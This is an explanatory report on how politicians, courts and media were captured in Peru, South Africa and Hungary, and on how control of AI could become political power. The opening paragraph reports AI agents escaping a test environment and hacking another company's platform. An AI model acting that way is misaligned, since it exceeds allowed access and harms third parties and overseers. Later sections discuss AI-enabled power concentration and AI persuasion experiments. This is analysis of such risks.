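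The most ambitious attempt so far came on November 12, 2026, when Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a San Francisco state court. The nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and hacked another company's platform. It relies on a broad California law against unlawful and unfair business practices, and it challenges practices including recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI*, 2026).

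The suit is at an early stage, and no defendant had responded when Bot Mutiny reported on it a day after the filing. It faces large obstacles. Since 2004, private plaintiffs have been able to sue under this law only if they themselves lost money or property. California's highest court eased that rule in 2023, when it allowed an organisation to count staff time diverted to fighting the practice it was suing over. The nonprofits would still have to persuade a state judge to halt the main work of five companies that the White House wants to move faster.

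The nonprofits' lawsuits may achieve something even if they fail. If the judge lets the case proceed, the nonprofits can demand internal documents about risks that outsiders can't otherwise assess, much as OpenAI demanded documents from its critics. But the companies could afford to fight those demands for years. Even a plaintiff with a good case needs a judge the other side can't bribe. Such judges were often hard to find in Peru in the 1990s, when Fujimori's intelligence chief bribed judges as well as media owners.

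## What happened where politicians, courts and media were captured together?

In Peru in the 1990s, Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran the intelligence service, controlled enough legislators, judges and television channels to keep President Alberto Fujimori in power, although the country formally had opposition parties, regular elections, a presidential term limit and a free press. South Africa under Jacob Zuma and Hungary under Viktor Orbán were captured by different methods, with partly similar results. All three systems fell, and in each case the people who ran them had overlooked or failed to control something that later mattered.

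### Montesinos's bribes

Montesinos made people sign receipts for their bribes and filmed many of the meetings. With more than 1,600 people in his network, he needed records. The tapes also proved that the recipients had taken the money, and they could have destroyed Fujimori, so the president couldn't safely fire Montesinos. McMillan and Zoido (2004), in *How to Subvert Democracy*, used the receipts, transcripts and later testimony to work out what Montesinos paid between 1998 and 2000, when his main aim was to get Fujimori a third term.

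Most of the legislators he bribed received $5,000 to $20,000 a month, compared with official pay of about $4,500 plus expenses. Senior judges mostly got $5,000 to $10,000, two or three times their salaries. The most-watched television channel got $1.5 million a month. In total, he paid legislators less than $300,000 a month, judges perhaps $250,000 (the records are incomplete), and television channels more than $3 million.

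Another station, Channel 2, let Montesinos review each day's news before it aired and agreed to broadcast nothing about politics without his written approval, in return for $500,000 a month. No court would have enforced such a contract, so he paid monthly, and an owner who broke the deal would lose the remaining payments. He also steered government advertising to friendly outlets and helped channels with their lawsuits and debts.

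Television cost Montesinos more than politicians or judges did, partly because he needed nearly all of it. Fujimori's party had won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress in 2000 and needed ten more for a majority. Montesinos paid twelve opposition members to switch parties and five to stay in theirs as informants. If one asked too much, he could approach dozens of others. On the Supreme Court, three judges out of five were enough. But each owner of a popular channel could demand a high price because, as in Besley and Prat's model, a single refusal could expose Montesinos. The owners were also richer than judges and politicians, though many of their channels were deep in debt.

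The prices alone aren't enough to support McMillan and Zoido's inference that television was the strongest check on the government. A buyer with many willing sellers pays little even for something vital, and Montesinos could hardly have done without a majority in Congress. Judges who already fear being fired can also be bribed for less, and Fujimori had weakened the judges years earlier without paying them. In 1992 he closed Congress and suspended the constitution, which let him gain control over the courts. By 1997 about 73% of judges held provisional posts, so the government could dismiss them.

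Their argument about how the checks depend on one another is more convincing. Suppose that controlling television alone is worth 60 to a captor and controlling the courts alone is worth nothing, because free channels would expose the crooked rulings and set off protests. If controlling both is worth 100, the courts are worth 40 to a captor who already has television. Economists call the two complements because having both is worth more than the sum of having each alone.

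The treatment of Baruch Ivcher, the majority owner of Channel 2, shows the courts and media working together in this way. In 1997 his channel reported on torture by the intelligence service and on Montesinos's unexplained income. Ivcher later said he had turned down a $19 million bribe. The government stripped him of his Peruvian citizenship, which the law required of anyone who owned a television channel, and a compliant judge handed control to minority shareholders who owed Montesinos favours. Montesinos could use force as well as money, and here it worked, but using it on someone prominent led to protests in Lima, a resolution in the US House of Representatives and a hearing at the Inter-American Court of Human Rights.

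### The channel he didn't buy

On September 14, 2000, opposition politicians held a press conference and played a tape of Montesinos paying a congressman, Alberto Kouri, $15,000 to change sides. Montesinos's bookkeeper had taken the tape from his office. Channel N, a cable news station with only tens of thousands of subscribers, showed it repeatedly. Montesinos had never bought Channel N. Its owner, the newspaper *El Comercio*, was financially sound and cared about its reputation, and Montesinos may also have thought the station's audience was too small to matter.

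Activists showed the tape on large screens in the streets for people without cable. The bribed channels then began to show it too, despite threats from Montesinos. Once so many people knew about the tape, the channels' silence was no longer worth much to him and would have damaged their credibility. Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned by fax, less than six months after the vote that was supposed to give him a third term.

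Exposure doesn't always bring down a corrupt leader. In Ukraine, also in 2000, an opposition politician released secret recordings in which President Leonid Kuchma ordered officials to harass opponents and manipulate the vote. The recordings also included talk of getting rid of a journalist, Georgy Gongadze, who was found beheaded. Thousands of people protested, but Kuchma waited them out. McMillan and Zoido suggest several reasons why Peru was different. Economic growth had slowed to 1.2% a year, Fujimori had just won a blatantly rigged election, and Peruvians could watch the money change hands, whereas Ukrainians had only audio and transcripts. Kuchma also controlled the newspapers and television, and Ukraine had nothing quite like Channel N. With only two cases, nobody can say which of these differences mattered most.

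### Firms that bought laws

In Peru an official did the buying, but Hellman and colleagues studied countries where firms did. In a 1999 survey, they asked managers at nearly 4,000 firms in 22 post-communist countries whether private payments to officials had directly and significantly affected their business. They asked about payments meant to influence parliament, the executive, the criminal and civil courts, the central bank and political parties, and used the share of managers who said yes to measure how captured each country was. They also identified "captor firms", which had themselves given officials private benefits to shape laws or rules.

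Hellman and Kaufmann's *State Capture in Transition* reports that in high-capture countries, captor firms grew more than twice as fast as other firms and were over five times as likely to say that their property rights had become more secure. In low-capture countries, captor firms gained little. But firms as a whole grew less than half as fast in high-capture countries as in low-capture ones, private investment was lower, and property was less secure for the average firm.

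These ratios imply that even the captors may have grown more slowly than ordinary firms in low-capture countries. Suppose that firms grew by an average of 10% in low-capture countries and 5% in high-capture ones. If one firm in ten in the high-capture countries was a captor and grew twice as fast as the rest, the captors grew by about 9% and the other firms by about 4.5%. However, a firm that gave up bribery on its own would not get the higher growth of a low-capture country, because its rivals would carry on bribing.

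The survey can't prove that capture caused the slower growth. Fast-growing firms have more money to spend on officials, and weak states may produce both capture and poor economies. The survey also left out the media. It measured firms buying influence over the state, so Belarus and Uzbekistan scored low because their dictators had little need to sell influence. Hungary also scored low, but the survey was done eleven years before Orbán's party won the majority it used to capture the state.

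A later survey of executives in 104 countries found that rich democracies can have little everyday bribery but a good deal of capture, including forms that are legal or nearly legal. According to Hellman and Kaufmann, the United States contrasted sharply with Scandinavia, where capture was low.

### Zuma and the Guptas

Hellman and Kaufmann wrote that summary for South Africa's Zondo Commission, a judicial inquiry that published its findings in 2022. The commission found that Zuma had helped the Guptas, three brothers who had gone into business with his son, gain control over public appointments and contracts. It estimated that capture had tainted state contracts worth about 57 billion rand (roughly $3.5 billion). Nearly all of that came from two state companies, the rail and port operator Transnet and the electricity company Eskom.

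Much of the commission's evidence came from officials who had refused to cooperate with the Gupta family. Themba Maseko, who ran the government's communications office, testified that Ajay Gupta told him in 2010 to direct state advertising to the family's new newspaper. Maseko refused, and the commission found that Zuma removed him for it. Mcebisi Jonas, the deputy finance minister, said that in 2015 the family offered him the top job at the ministry and 600 million rand. He also refused. That December Zuma fired the finance minister and appointed a little-known legislator, but the currency fell so sharply that he replaced the new minister within four days.

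Prosecutors were among the first to fail, dropping corruption charges against Zuma weeks before he became president in 2009. Parliament also did little to check him, because the ruling African National Congress (ANC) held a large majority and repeatedly voted down motions of no confidence in him.

The courts and most of the press stayed independent. The Guptas owned a newspaper and a television news channel, but journalists at other outlets published a large cache of leaked Gupta emails in 2017. In 2016, Thuli Madonsela, an official who investigated misconduct in government, had ordered a judicial inquiry and required the chief justice, instead of Zuma, to choose the judge who would lead it. Zuma challenged this in court and lost. The country's biggest banks also closed the accounts of Gupta companies, which made it hard for those companies to do business.

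None of this removed Zuma directly. In December 2017 Cyril Ramaphosa beat Zuma's preferred successor for the ANC leadership by 179 votes out of about 4,700, and two months later the party forced Zuma to resign. If 90 of Ramaphosa's delegates had voted the other way, the capture might have continued under another president.

Holding people to account was harder. Zuma refused to testify to the commission. The Constitutional Court jailed him for contempt in 2021, and more than 300 people died in the riots that followed. The Guptas had left the country by then, and in 2023 a Dubai court refused to extradite two of the brothers.

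### Orbán's Hungary

Viktor Orbán took control of Hungary's institutions without a coup and mostly without illegal bribes. His party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010, enough to write a new constitution by itself. According to Global Rift's *Can Hungary Undo Orbánism Without Copying It?* (2026), the party then filled the Constitutional Court, the prosecution service, the media regulator and the audit office with loyalists, many of them on terms of nine or twelve years. In 2011 the government lowered the retirement age for judges to 62, which forced out hundreds of senior judges at once. The European Union's top court ruled against this the next year, but by the time Hungary reversed the change, the government had already altered the makeup of the courts.

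Fidesz and its allies also came to control about 80% of the media market. ABC News' *Hungarian journalists feel the pressure lifting after Orbán's defeat* (2026) reports that state advertising supported much of it, and that up to 90% of this advertising went to pro-Fidesz outlets. The study of Hungarian advertising favours described earlier found the same kind of exchange.

Orbán still lost the election of April 12, 2026. On a record turnout of 79%, the Tisza party won 53.2% of the list vote to 38.6% for Fidesz. Tisza's leader, Péter Magyar, had spent two decades in Fidesz circles and broke with the party in 2024, after a presidential pardon scandal. Fidesz's hold on newspapers and broadcasters didn't extend to social media, where Magyar campaigned heavily. In *How Is Hungary's New Government Doing?*, Carothers (2026) considers corruption a primary reason Fidesz lost so much support.

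Fidesz's own election rules, which favour the largest party, made its defeat worse. In 2022 they gave Fidesz 135 of the 199 seats for 54% of the list vote, and in 2026 they gave Tisza 141 for a slightly smaller share. Changing the constitution takes 133 seats. Under a purely proportional system, Tisza would have won fewer than 110 and governed with Orbán's appointees still protected by his constitution. The rules entrenched Fidesz's power only while it remained the largest party. Myanmar's military chose a safer method when it reserved a quarter of parliament for itself, because those seats didn't depend on election results.

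Magyar's government has undone a lot in seven months. Parliament abolished an office that Fidesz had used to investigate journalists and civil groups, removed President Tamás Sulyok, and set a retirement age for Constitutional Court judges that ended the term of the court's president, an Orbán ally. The governing and opposition parties now nominate equal numbers to the media council, where every member used to be a Fidesz nominee. The EU has released €4.2 billion of the money it had blocked.

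The pro-Fidesz press shrank quickly once the state stopped advertising in it. By June the daily *Magyar Nemzet* had dismissed half its staff and planned to publish only once a week, according to Novinky's *V Maďarsku kolabují média, která podporovala Orbánovu vládu* (2026). This suggests much of this press had depended more on public money than on readers. An outlet funded by its owner's private fortune wouldn't have this weakness.

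Carothers expects the recovery of stolen assets to be slow because much of the corruption was legal under laws Fidesz had written. Tisza could also entrench itself. One of its amendments limits members of parliament to 12 years, including past terms, which mostly affects the opposition because Tisza's members are new. Sulyok said that his removal "inflicts a deep wound on the constitutional values of democracy". Sereg (2026), in *Egyre több a kérdőjel Sulyok Tamás ügyében, a kormány lépése is bekavart*, reports that the Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, will take up the matter on December 11 and 12.

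### How the three systems ended

| | Peru | South Africa | Hungary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who led | An intelligence chief, for the president | A business family and the president | A prime minister |
| What failed early | Congress and the courts | Prosecutors and state companies | The constitution and the top court |
| What survived | A cable channel and a few newspapers | Courts, most of the press, banks | The vote count, social media, some independent outlets |
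| How long it lasted | About 8 years | About 9 years | 16 years |
| What ended it | A leaked tape and protests | A party leadership contest | An election |

No single institution was decisive everywhere. Television seemed to be the crucial check in Peru, but Orbán lost even with most of the media on his side. Courts helped expose the Guptas, but Peru's courts had mostly failed by the time Fujimori fell. The three channels reinforce one another, but more complete capture didn't always last longer. Montesinos controlled courts and television more fully than the Guptas did, yet his system was the shortest-lived and collapsed within weeks of the first tape.

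Insiders mattered in every case. Montesinos's bookkeeper took the tape, South African officials refused bribes and testified, and Magyar had been a Fidesz insider. Capturing a state takes the cooperation of hundreds or thousands of people, any of whom may talk, refuse or become a rival. A captor who could replace many of them with AI systems would face less of this risk.

These endings are less reassuring about capture led by companies. In all three countries the system depended on particular politicians, and it broke when they lost office. Even the Guptas had little power without Zuma. A firm that several parties need can make a new deal with whoever wins, and voters can't remove it. Russia's oligarchs did lose their hold over the state, but they lost it to Putin rather than to the public.

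### The captures that nobody can study

All three cases are well documented because the captures ended. Peru's Congress obtained the tapes only after Fujimori fell, and the Zondo Commission began its hearings months after Zuma resigned. If ten countries were captured and only three of the captures ended, historians would mostly study those three, because the files would be available, and might conclude that capture always ends.

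Leaving out unfinished captures also tends to make capture look shorter than it is. The three captures lasted 11 years on average. Adding Putin's Russia, where the same leader has been in power for about 26 years and controls parliament, the courts and television, raises the average to almost 15 years, and that figure is still rising. Four hand-picked cases can't give a real estimate of how long capture lasts.

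The record also leaves out many early failures, which biases it somewhat the other way. An attempt at capture that a court or a newspaper stops in its first year seldom gets a commission of inquiry. Bribery may also look more central to capture than it is, because Montesinos paid cash and kept receipts and tapes. A company that gets the law it wants through legal donations, jobs and advice doesn't leave that kind of evidence.

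The survey of post-communist firms avoids part of this problem because they answered questions about capture while it was going on. But it covers only one year, so it can't show how many of those captures ended or how long the others lasted.

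## How could control of AI become political power?

Montesinos needed more than 1,600 people to keep Fujimori in power, and the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak. As 80,000 Hours points out, anyone attempting something on that scale has had to persuade a workforce to cooperate, but AI systems could do much of the work without needing to be persuaded.

Carvalho describes in detail how AI companies might turn this advantage into political power. In part of this account, a series of events leads governments to depend on a few companies, but it would not play out if rivals could catch up cheaply. Carvalho also argues that automation would remove elites' reasons for sharing power, which could happen however many AI companies there are.

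### Exemptions and the security state

Planning rules, energy regulation, copyright and privacy law all slow AI companies down, because data centres need land and electricity and AI models need data. Carvalho expects governments to waive such rules for the AI industry because they fear falling behind China and need economic growth to pay for pensions and health care.

The American record only partly fits Carvalho's expectations. President Trump cancelled his predecessor's order on AI safety on his first day back in office, but Congress has not overridden the states' AI laws. Local voters have also blocked many data centres, which Carvalho expects to be among the first things governments exempt.

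The government then gets involved in the companies. A trained model is a file that a spy could copy remotely, so the state has reason to guard it, especially if the model could help someone design a biological weapon. Officials may also limit competition, because a government in a race with China wants the most capable model and may favour the company most likely to build it, whereas investors will often fund a cheaper model that is good enough to sell. Carvalho thinks the AI industry could eventually merge with the military, the intelligence agencies and their contractors.

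Carvalho cites Stargate as an early sign of the government picking winners. OpenAI and its partners lead the $500 billion data-centre venture, which was announced at the White House in January 2025. But private investors promised the money, so Stargate is better evidence of political favour than of public funding. The Pentagon signed contracts with four competing AI developers in 2025, so when it got into a dispute with one of them, Anthropic, it could turn to the others. A closer merger of government and AI companies might give officials more power over the companies, rather than the reverse.

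### Cheap capital and dependent customers

Carvalho next describes how the favoured companies could expand into the rest of the economy. Government backing lets them raise money more cheaply than other firms. Suppose a power company earns $80 million a year. A buyer who needs an 8% return can pay $1 billion for it, but an AI company that needs only 4% can pay $2 billion. If AI companies outbid other buyers often enough, they end up owning their energy suppliers, chip makers and many of the businesses that use their models.

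AI companies have raised plenty of money without government backing. Anthropic expected to net about $117 billion from its stock-market listing and a private share sale in November 2026 (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Google put in about $10 billion. Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and offers to lend it the money to buy it, also bought about $1 billion of stock. These deals tie a few large companies closely together, but they fall far short of the takeover of whole industries that Carvalho describes.

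An AI company can also take a customer's profits without buying the customer's business. Suppose an insurer replaces 100 claims clerks, who cost $10 million a year, with an AI service that costs $2 million. Once the clerks are gone, the AI company can raise its price to nearly $10 million before it would be cheaper for the insurer to hire people again. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

The threat disappears if another AI company will do the same work for $2 million. Carvalho's version therefore requires the leading companies to act together, which is easier if the government has limited their number. But prices have been falling. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) reports that in 2025 OpenAI charged $10 for its o3 model to read a million tokens, or short pieces of text, and then $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5.

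### Taxes and access

A company that dominated much of the economy could lobby, donate and reward its allies on a larger scale than any company does now, and AI might help it persuade voters. The 2026 midterms suggest that spending alone might not gain it much power. Carvalho's more novel concerns are tax revenue and access to AI.

Individual income tax and payroll taxes raise more than 80% of US federal revenue, and corporate income tax raises about a tenth. If AI replaced a large share of workers, revenue would fall just as more people needed benefits. The government would have to tax companies and capital instead, and Carvalho expects the AI industry to want a say in how that money is spent. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) finds that a concentrated AI industry earns larger profits, which make it easier to fund payments to everyone else, but also has more bargaining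 power.

Paying most of a country's taxes doesn't put a company in charge, though. Many oil-rich states depend on one industry, and their rulers usually control it. Data centres are also hard to move once built. Governments outside the United States have less leverage, because an American AI company can book its profits in a tax haven. Those governments could lose the income tax and get little in return.

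A company could also deny its AI to people it dislikes. If newspapers, law firms and hospitals all ran on AI, losing access would be a little like losing electricity. Carvalho adds that the company could instead secretly give a critic's AI agents a slightly worse model, and the critic would struggle to prove it. Withdrawing AI from a whole country would have the effect of a national strike.

Withdrawing access to AI has a commercial precedent. In June 2025, after reports that OpenAI was about to buy the coding software company Windsurf, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models with only a few days' notice. Windsurf could still offer its customers models from Google and others. A newspaper that lost access in the same way would be safe as long as it could switch to another provider.

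### When elites no longer need people

Rich and powerful people have always needed others to work, pay taxes and fight. Carvalho's other argument is that AI could end this need, even if no small group of companies stays ahead. Following earlier work by Acemoglu and Robinson, Carvalho argues that European elites extended the vote in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries to head off revolution, and later paid for schools and hospitals partly because industry needed healthy, educated workers. If machines did the work and the fighting, a strike would cost their owners nothing, and the owners would have no financial reason to keep anyone else healthy or educated.

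Carvalho imagines a family that owns a car factory. Today the family sells cars, pays wages and spends the profits on food, cooks and cleaners, and the government collects tax at almost every step. With advanced robots, the family could use the factory to make machines that grow its food and clean its house. It would then sell nothing and employ nobody, so there would be little to tax. This is an extreme case, since even that family would need metal, chips and electricity from somebody.

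AI could also make unrest easier to put down. Carvalho cites research finding that local governments in China respond to protests by buying facial-recognition technology, and that these purchases reduce later unrest. This is some of the best evidence in the argument because it is about events that have already happened.

The history is less settled than Carvalho's summary suggests. Britain gave nearly all men the vote in 1918, after needing millions of them as soldiers in the First World War, which fits the theory well. But other economists whom Carvalho cites explain the spread of voting through competition within the elite. Lizzeri and Persico argue that some members of the elite wanted a larger electorate because it would push politicians to provide public services instead of favours. Members of the elite could still have that motive after automation.

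Pensioners are a harder case for the theory. They mostly do no paid work, can't strike and don't fight, yet they are among the best-protected groups in rich democracies, in large part because they vote. It's less clear that voting would protect people if nearly everyone were in that position, since today's pensioners rely on workers who pay taxes and expect to retire themselves.

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) makes a similar argument by analogy with the "resource curse", the tendency of some oil-rich states to neglect their people because the states' revenue comes from oil. A government that lived on AI revenue would have as little reason to invest in its citizens. The analogy also offers some hope, because Norway was already a strong democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it remained one. If AI works the same way, its effect on a country will depend heavily on how strong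 the country's institutions are when the revenue arrives.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence step by step, without anyone seeking power, as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government. A company automates because its competitors do, and a ministry automates because it is cheaper. Each decision may be sensible, but economies and states serve people partly because they can't run without them, and replacing people with AI weakens that reason. Carvalho expects a small elite to end up in control, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that even the owners of AI systems may lose control, because owners who overrule their systems fall behind those who don't.

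80,000 Hours also worries that governments would stop needing their voters, but it adds a case in which one company or country outgrows everyone else. Suppose a company starts with 1% of the world economy and grows by 30% a year while everyone else grows by 3%. After 20 years it is as large as the rest of the world combined, and after 40 it has 99% of the world economy. No company earns 1% of world output today, and the company would have to hold off every competitor for decades to keep growing this fast. 80,000 Hours calls the idea speculative.

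These accounts depend heavily on how much work AI automates. If AI did 70% of the work, the people doing the other 30% could still strike, and those whom machines couldn't replace might have more leverage than they do now. People who had lost their jobs would have to rely on those workers or on their own votes.

### Who controls the companies?

If AI companies gained this kind of power, it would matter who controlled them. Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public created five classes of common stock, only one of which is for sale (Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). A holding company owned by the seven co-founders has a single "Class F" share with 50.1% of the vote on most matters (Wise (2026), *Anthropic IPO Live*), enough to outvote someone who bought every share on the market. The arrangement ends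 only if fewer than three of the founders remain in the holding company for 90 days.

However, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, not the founders, chooses most of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) explains that the trust had also left one of its four seats on the seven-member board empty before the share sale, and that the chief executive could break a tie. The trust seems able to check a founder who acts alone, but much less able to check founders who agree with each other and have the employees' support.

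A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, formally controls OpenAI. Since a reorganisation in October 2025, it has appointed the directors of the for-profit company and can remove them. At the time of the reorganisation, the foundation owned about 26% of the company, slightly less than Microsoft did. Nearly all the same people sat on both boards, so the foundation could do little to check the company's directors.

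OpenAI's history also shows that legal authority over a company can be too little to control it. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. The board had the legal power to remove him, but OpenAI could not run without its staff. Employees could make the same threat against a chief executive who was abusing the company's power, but it would be much weaker if AI systems did the research.

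Founder control is common in this industry. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold most of the votes at Google's parent company, Alphabet. Founder control can protect a company from investors who want quick profits at the expense of safety. But outside shareholders, who can replace the managers of an ordinary company, could do little to stop a controlling founder who set out to capture a government.

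### Why rivals may keep up

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. The AI market looks like one because a company pays to train a model only once, however many customers it serves. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) see monopoly or oligopoly at several levels of the industry. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) expected the market for the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly, with much stronger competition among other models.

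Goldstein and Salib disagree, arguing that the cost of training should be compared with the size of the market and is low by that measure. In their example, a company spends $1 billion on training and $5 billion on running its model, and takes in more than $10 billion. If two companies each trained a model and split those customers, their combined costs would be $7 billion, so both could still make money unless competition cut their revenue by about a third.

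Rivals can also wait for training costs to fall. OpenAI spent over $100 million training GPT-4, the best model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek produced a better one for just over $5 million. Critics object that this figure leaves out the research that made it possible, but Goldstein and Salib reply that anyone can now repeat the training at that price. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $125 million in two years.

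DeepSeek and several other developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Goldstein and Salib put these models about six months behind the frontier, so a company that cut off its critics would deny them only six months of progress. It would also have rivals at the frontier, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have all had a plausible claim to the best model within the past few years. Google looked like the obvious future monopolist in 2017, when it had just invented the design behind today's language models, but two start-ups overtook it.

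Social media companies kept their lead because each new user made the service more valuable to the others. Goldstein and Salib think this effect is weak in AI. Developers now improve their models mainly by having them practise on problems whose answers a computer can check, so user data matters much less than it once did.

Goldstein and Salib imagine a competitive AI industry in 2045, when the world economy has grown to $672 trillion and four AI companies have automated 6% of it. Each company takes in $10 trillion a year but keeps only 1% as profit, as a grocery chain might, because customers can easily switch. Most of the benefit goes to the rest of society. Yet Goldstein and Salib describe these companies as "immensely powerful". One reason may be that each would make $100 billion a year in profit, more than a thousand times what AI super PACs spent on House and Senate races in 2026.

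The argument also covers only the models. *Artificial Intelligence* measures each layer of the industry on a standard index of concentration, on which a single seller scores 10,000. The use of AI models scores about 1,150, which is low. Advanced chip packaging scores 8,100, and the machines that print the chips score close to the maximum. A government that controlled exports of those machines could decide who can compete, even if the market for models stayed open.

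Competing at the frontier also costs much more than a single training run. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure in Anthropic's filing. Goldstein and Salib could fairly answer that much of this pays for serving customers, so a smaller rival would need less of it. But the rival would still have to obtain the chips.

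Carvalho accepted much of the case for competition, and thought a world without a lasting lead had become more likely after DeepSeek's releases. In that world, a threat to withhold AI would have little effect because small organisations could run capable systems themselves. But Carvalho gave two reasons why power might still concentrate. The government could restrict advanced models on security grounds, which would protect the leading companies by law. Or the profits could go to whoever builds the most popular products on top of the models, much as Google and Amazon profited more from the internet than the makers of network equipment did.

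Competition also wouldn't restore workers' leverage. Four companies selling cheap AI would replace people at least as fast as one selling it at a high price. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) accept that the gains from automation may go to a few companies, but point out that people will still be able to vote for taxes and regulation. How much those votes can achieve depends on elections, courts and news outlets, which a group trying to seize power would try to control.

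### Is AI research widening anyone's lead?

If AI began to do most of the research on AI, the company with the best model would improve it fastest, and its rivals might stop catching up. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "winner takes all" dynamic. Suppose a company doubles its speed while a rival six months behind continues at the old rate. After a year, the leader has made two years of progress at the old rate and the rival has made one, so the gap has grown to 18 months. The gap doesn't grow if both companies double their speed.

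METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, has found some evidence of such a speed-up. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, it estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the gain probably came from AI's help with the research. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a plan to automate its own research and a warning that it will lose to its rivals if it fails.

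Google DeepMind reported the opposite in October. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, AI wrote most of the company's production code, but its internal measure of progress had risen at a steady rate, and humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed one unusually strong model to more computing power and investment. A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's most senior executives, told an interviewer that recent gains were due in large part to AI helping to build its successors. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless much changed in a few weeks or he was using a looser standard.

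OpenAI seems to be speeding up too. METR calculated from figures OpenAI published in November that the text-prediction errors of OpenAI's base models had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous four years. This measures one stage of training rather than overall ability, and it doesn't show how much of the speedup was due to AI.

If all three companies are accelerating, none of them is necessarily pulling away from the other two. Developers of open-weight models could still fall behind, because they have less computing power to spend on automated research. Goldstein and Salib's six-month figure can't show whether this is happening, because it describes an earlier period and compares only models that companies have released. Stix and colleagues expect companies to keep more of their best systems to themselves as those systems become more useful for research.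 If that happens, a growing lead might not show up in any public comparison.

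## Can AI systems shift public opinion for those who control them?

Even if automation took away people's power to strike, they could still vote. Voting would protect them less if the owners of AI systems could influence their choices. The captor in Besley and Prat's model can only hide true stories from voters, but a company with a chatbot can talk to voters directly.

AI could influence voters in two ways. A campaign can pay for AI to argue with them by text message or on social media, much as it now pays for advertising and canvassers. Anyone with money can do this, including the AI industry's opponents. A company can also adjust the assistant that people already use for recipes and homework so that its everyday answers favour the company's interests. AI is very good at persuading people in conversations about politics, but in the best test so far, a slanted assistant had little effect,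 partly because politics seldom came up.

### What an elite would do with cheap persuasion

A ruling elite that could persuade people cheaply might be expected to make everyone agree with it. Kunievsky (2025), in *Polarization by Design*, finds that it may do better to keep the public evenly divided. In the model, an elite chooses between two policies in each period and needs half the public to support its choice. Events determine which policy it wants, so it can't be sure what it will want next. It can move public support from *p* to *p′*, and it picks the *p′* that maximises

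*u*(*p′*) − *c*(*p′* − *p*) + *β* × E[*V*(*p′*)]

The first term is the value to the elite of getting its policy now. The second is the cost of persuasion, which rises more and more steeply as the shift in opinion gets larger. The third is what the elite expects to gain later if it starts the next period from *p′*, discounted by *β*.

Suppose the elite values getting its policy at 10, moving support by *x* percentage points costs *x*²/25, and the elite doesn't discount the future. This year it wants a tax cut, which 65% of people support, but there is an even chance that next year it will want the opposite. If it does nothing now and then changes its mind, it will have to move support by 15 points at a cost of 9, so the expected cost is 4.5. If it spends 1 now to reduce support to 60%, changing its mind would cost only 4 more, and the expected total is 3. The elite therefore pays to weaken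 support for a policy it favours, because when support is close to 50%, it costs little to move the majority to either side.

If persuasion cost ten times as much, the elite would not try to change public opinion, because moving support by 15 points would cost 90. Kunievsky expects AI to make persuasion cheaper, which in the model divides the public faster.

Competition between elites can reverse this result. Suppose a rival who always wants the opposite of what the first elite wants takes over next year. With support at 65%, the rival would spend 9 to overturn the tax cut and gain 10. But if the first elite raises support to 66%, at almost no cost, the rival would have to spend 10.24, so it would leave the policy alone. Each elite therefore has a reason to build a large majority. This protection fails if persuasion becomes very cheap. At a twentieth of the original cost, reducing support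 from 100% to 50% would cost only 5, so no majority would be safe. In Kunievsky's simulations, rival elites with very cheap persuasion go back to dividing the public.

The model fits some political leaders better than it fits an AI company that wants light regulation every year, because an elite that was certain of its future wishes would need only a bare majority and would have no reason to divide the public. Division here means an even split on one question rather than hostility between two camps. The model also assumes that opinion stays where the elite puts it, but in experiments most of the change wears off.

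### A few minutes with a persuasive chatbot

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 AI models instructed to change their minds. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and, across the conditions tested, raised people's agreement with the view the AI argued for by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would raise it by 15.9 points. A month later, people who had talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o still showed between 36% and 42% of the original change.

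Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. Filling the conversation with factual claims worked better but made the claims less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to rely on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

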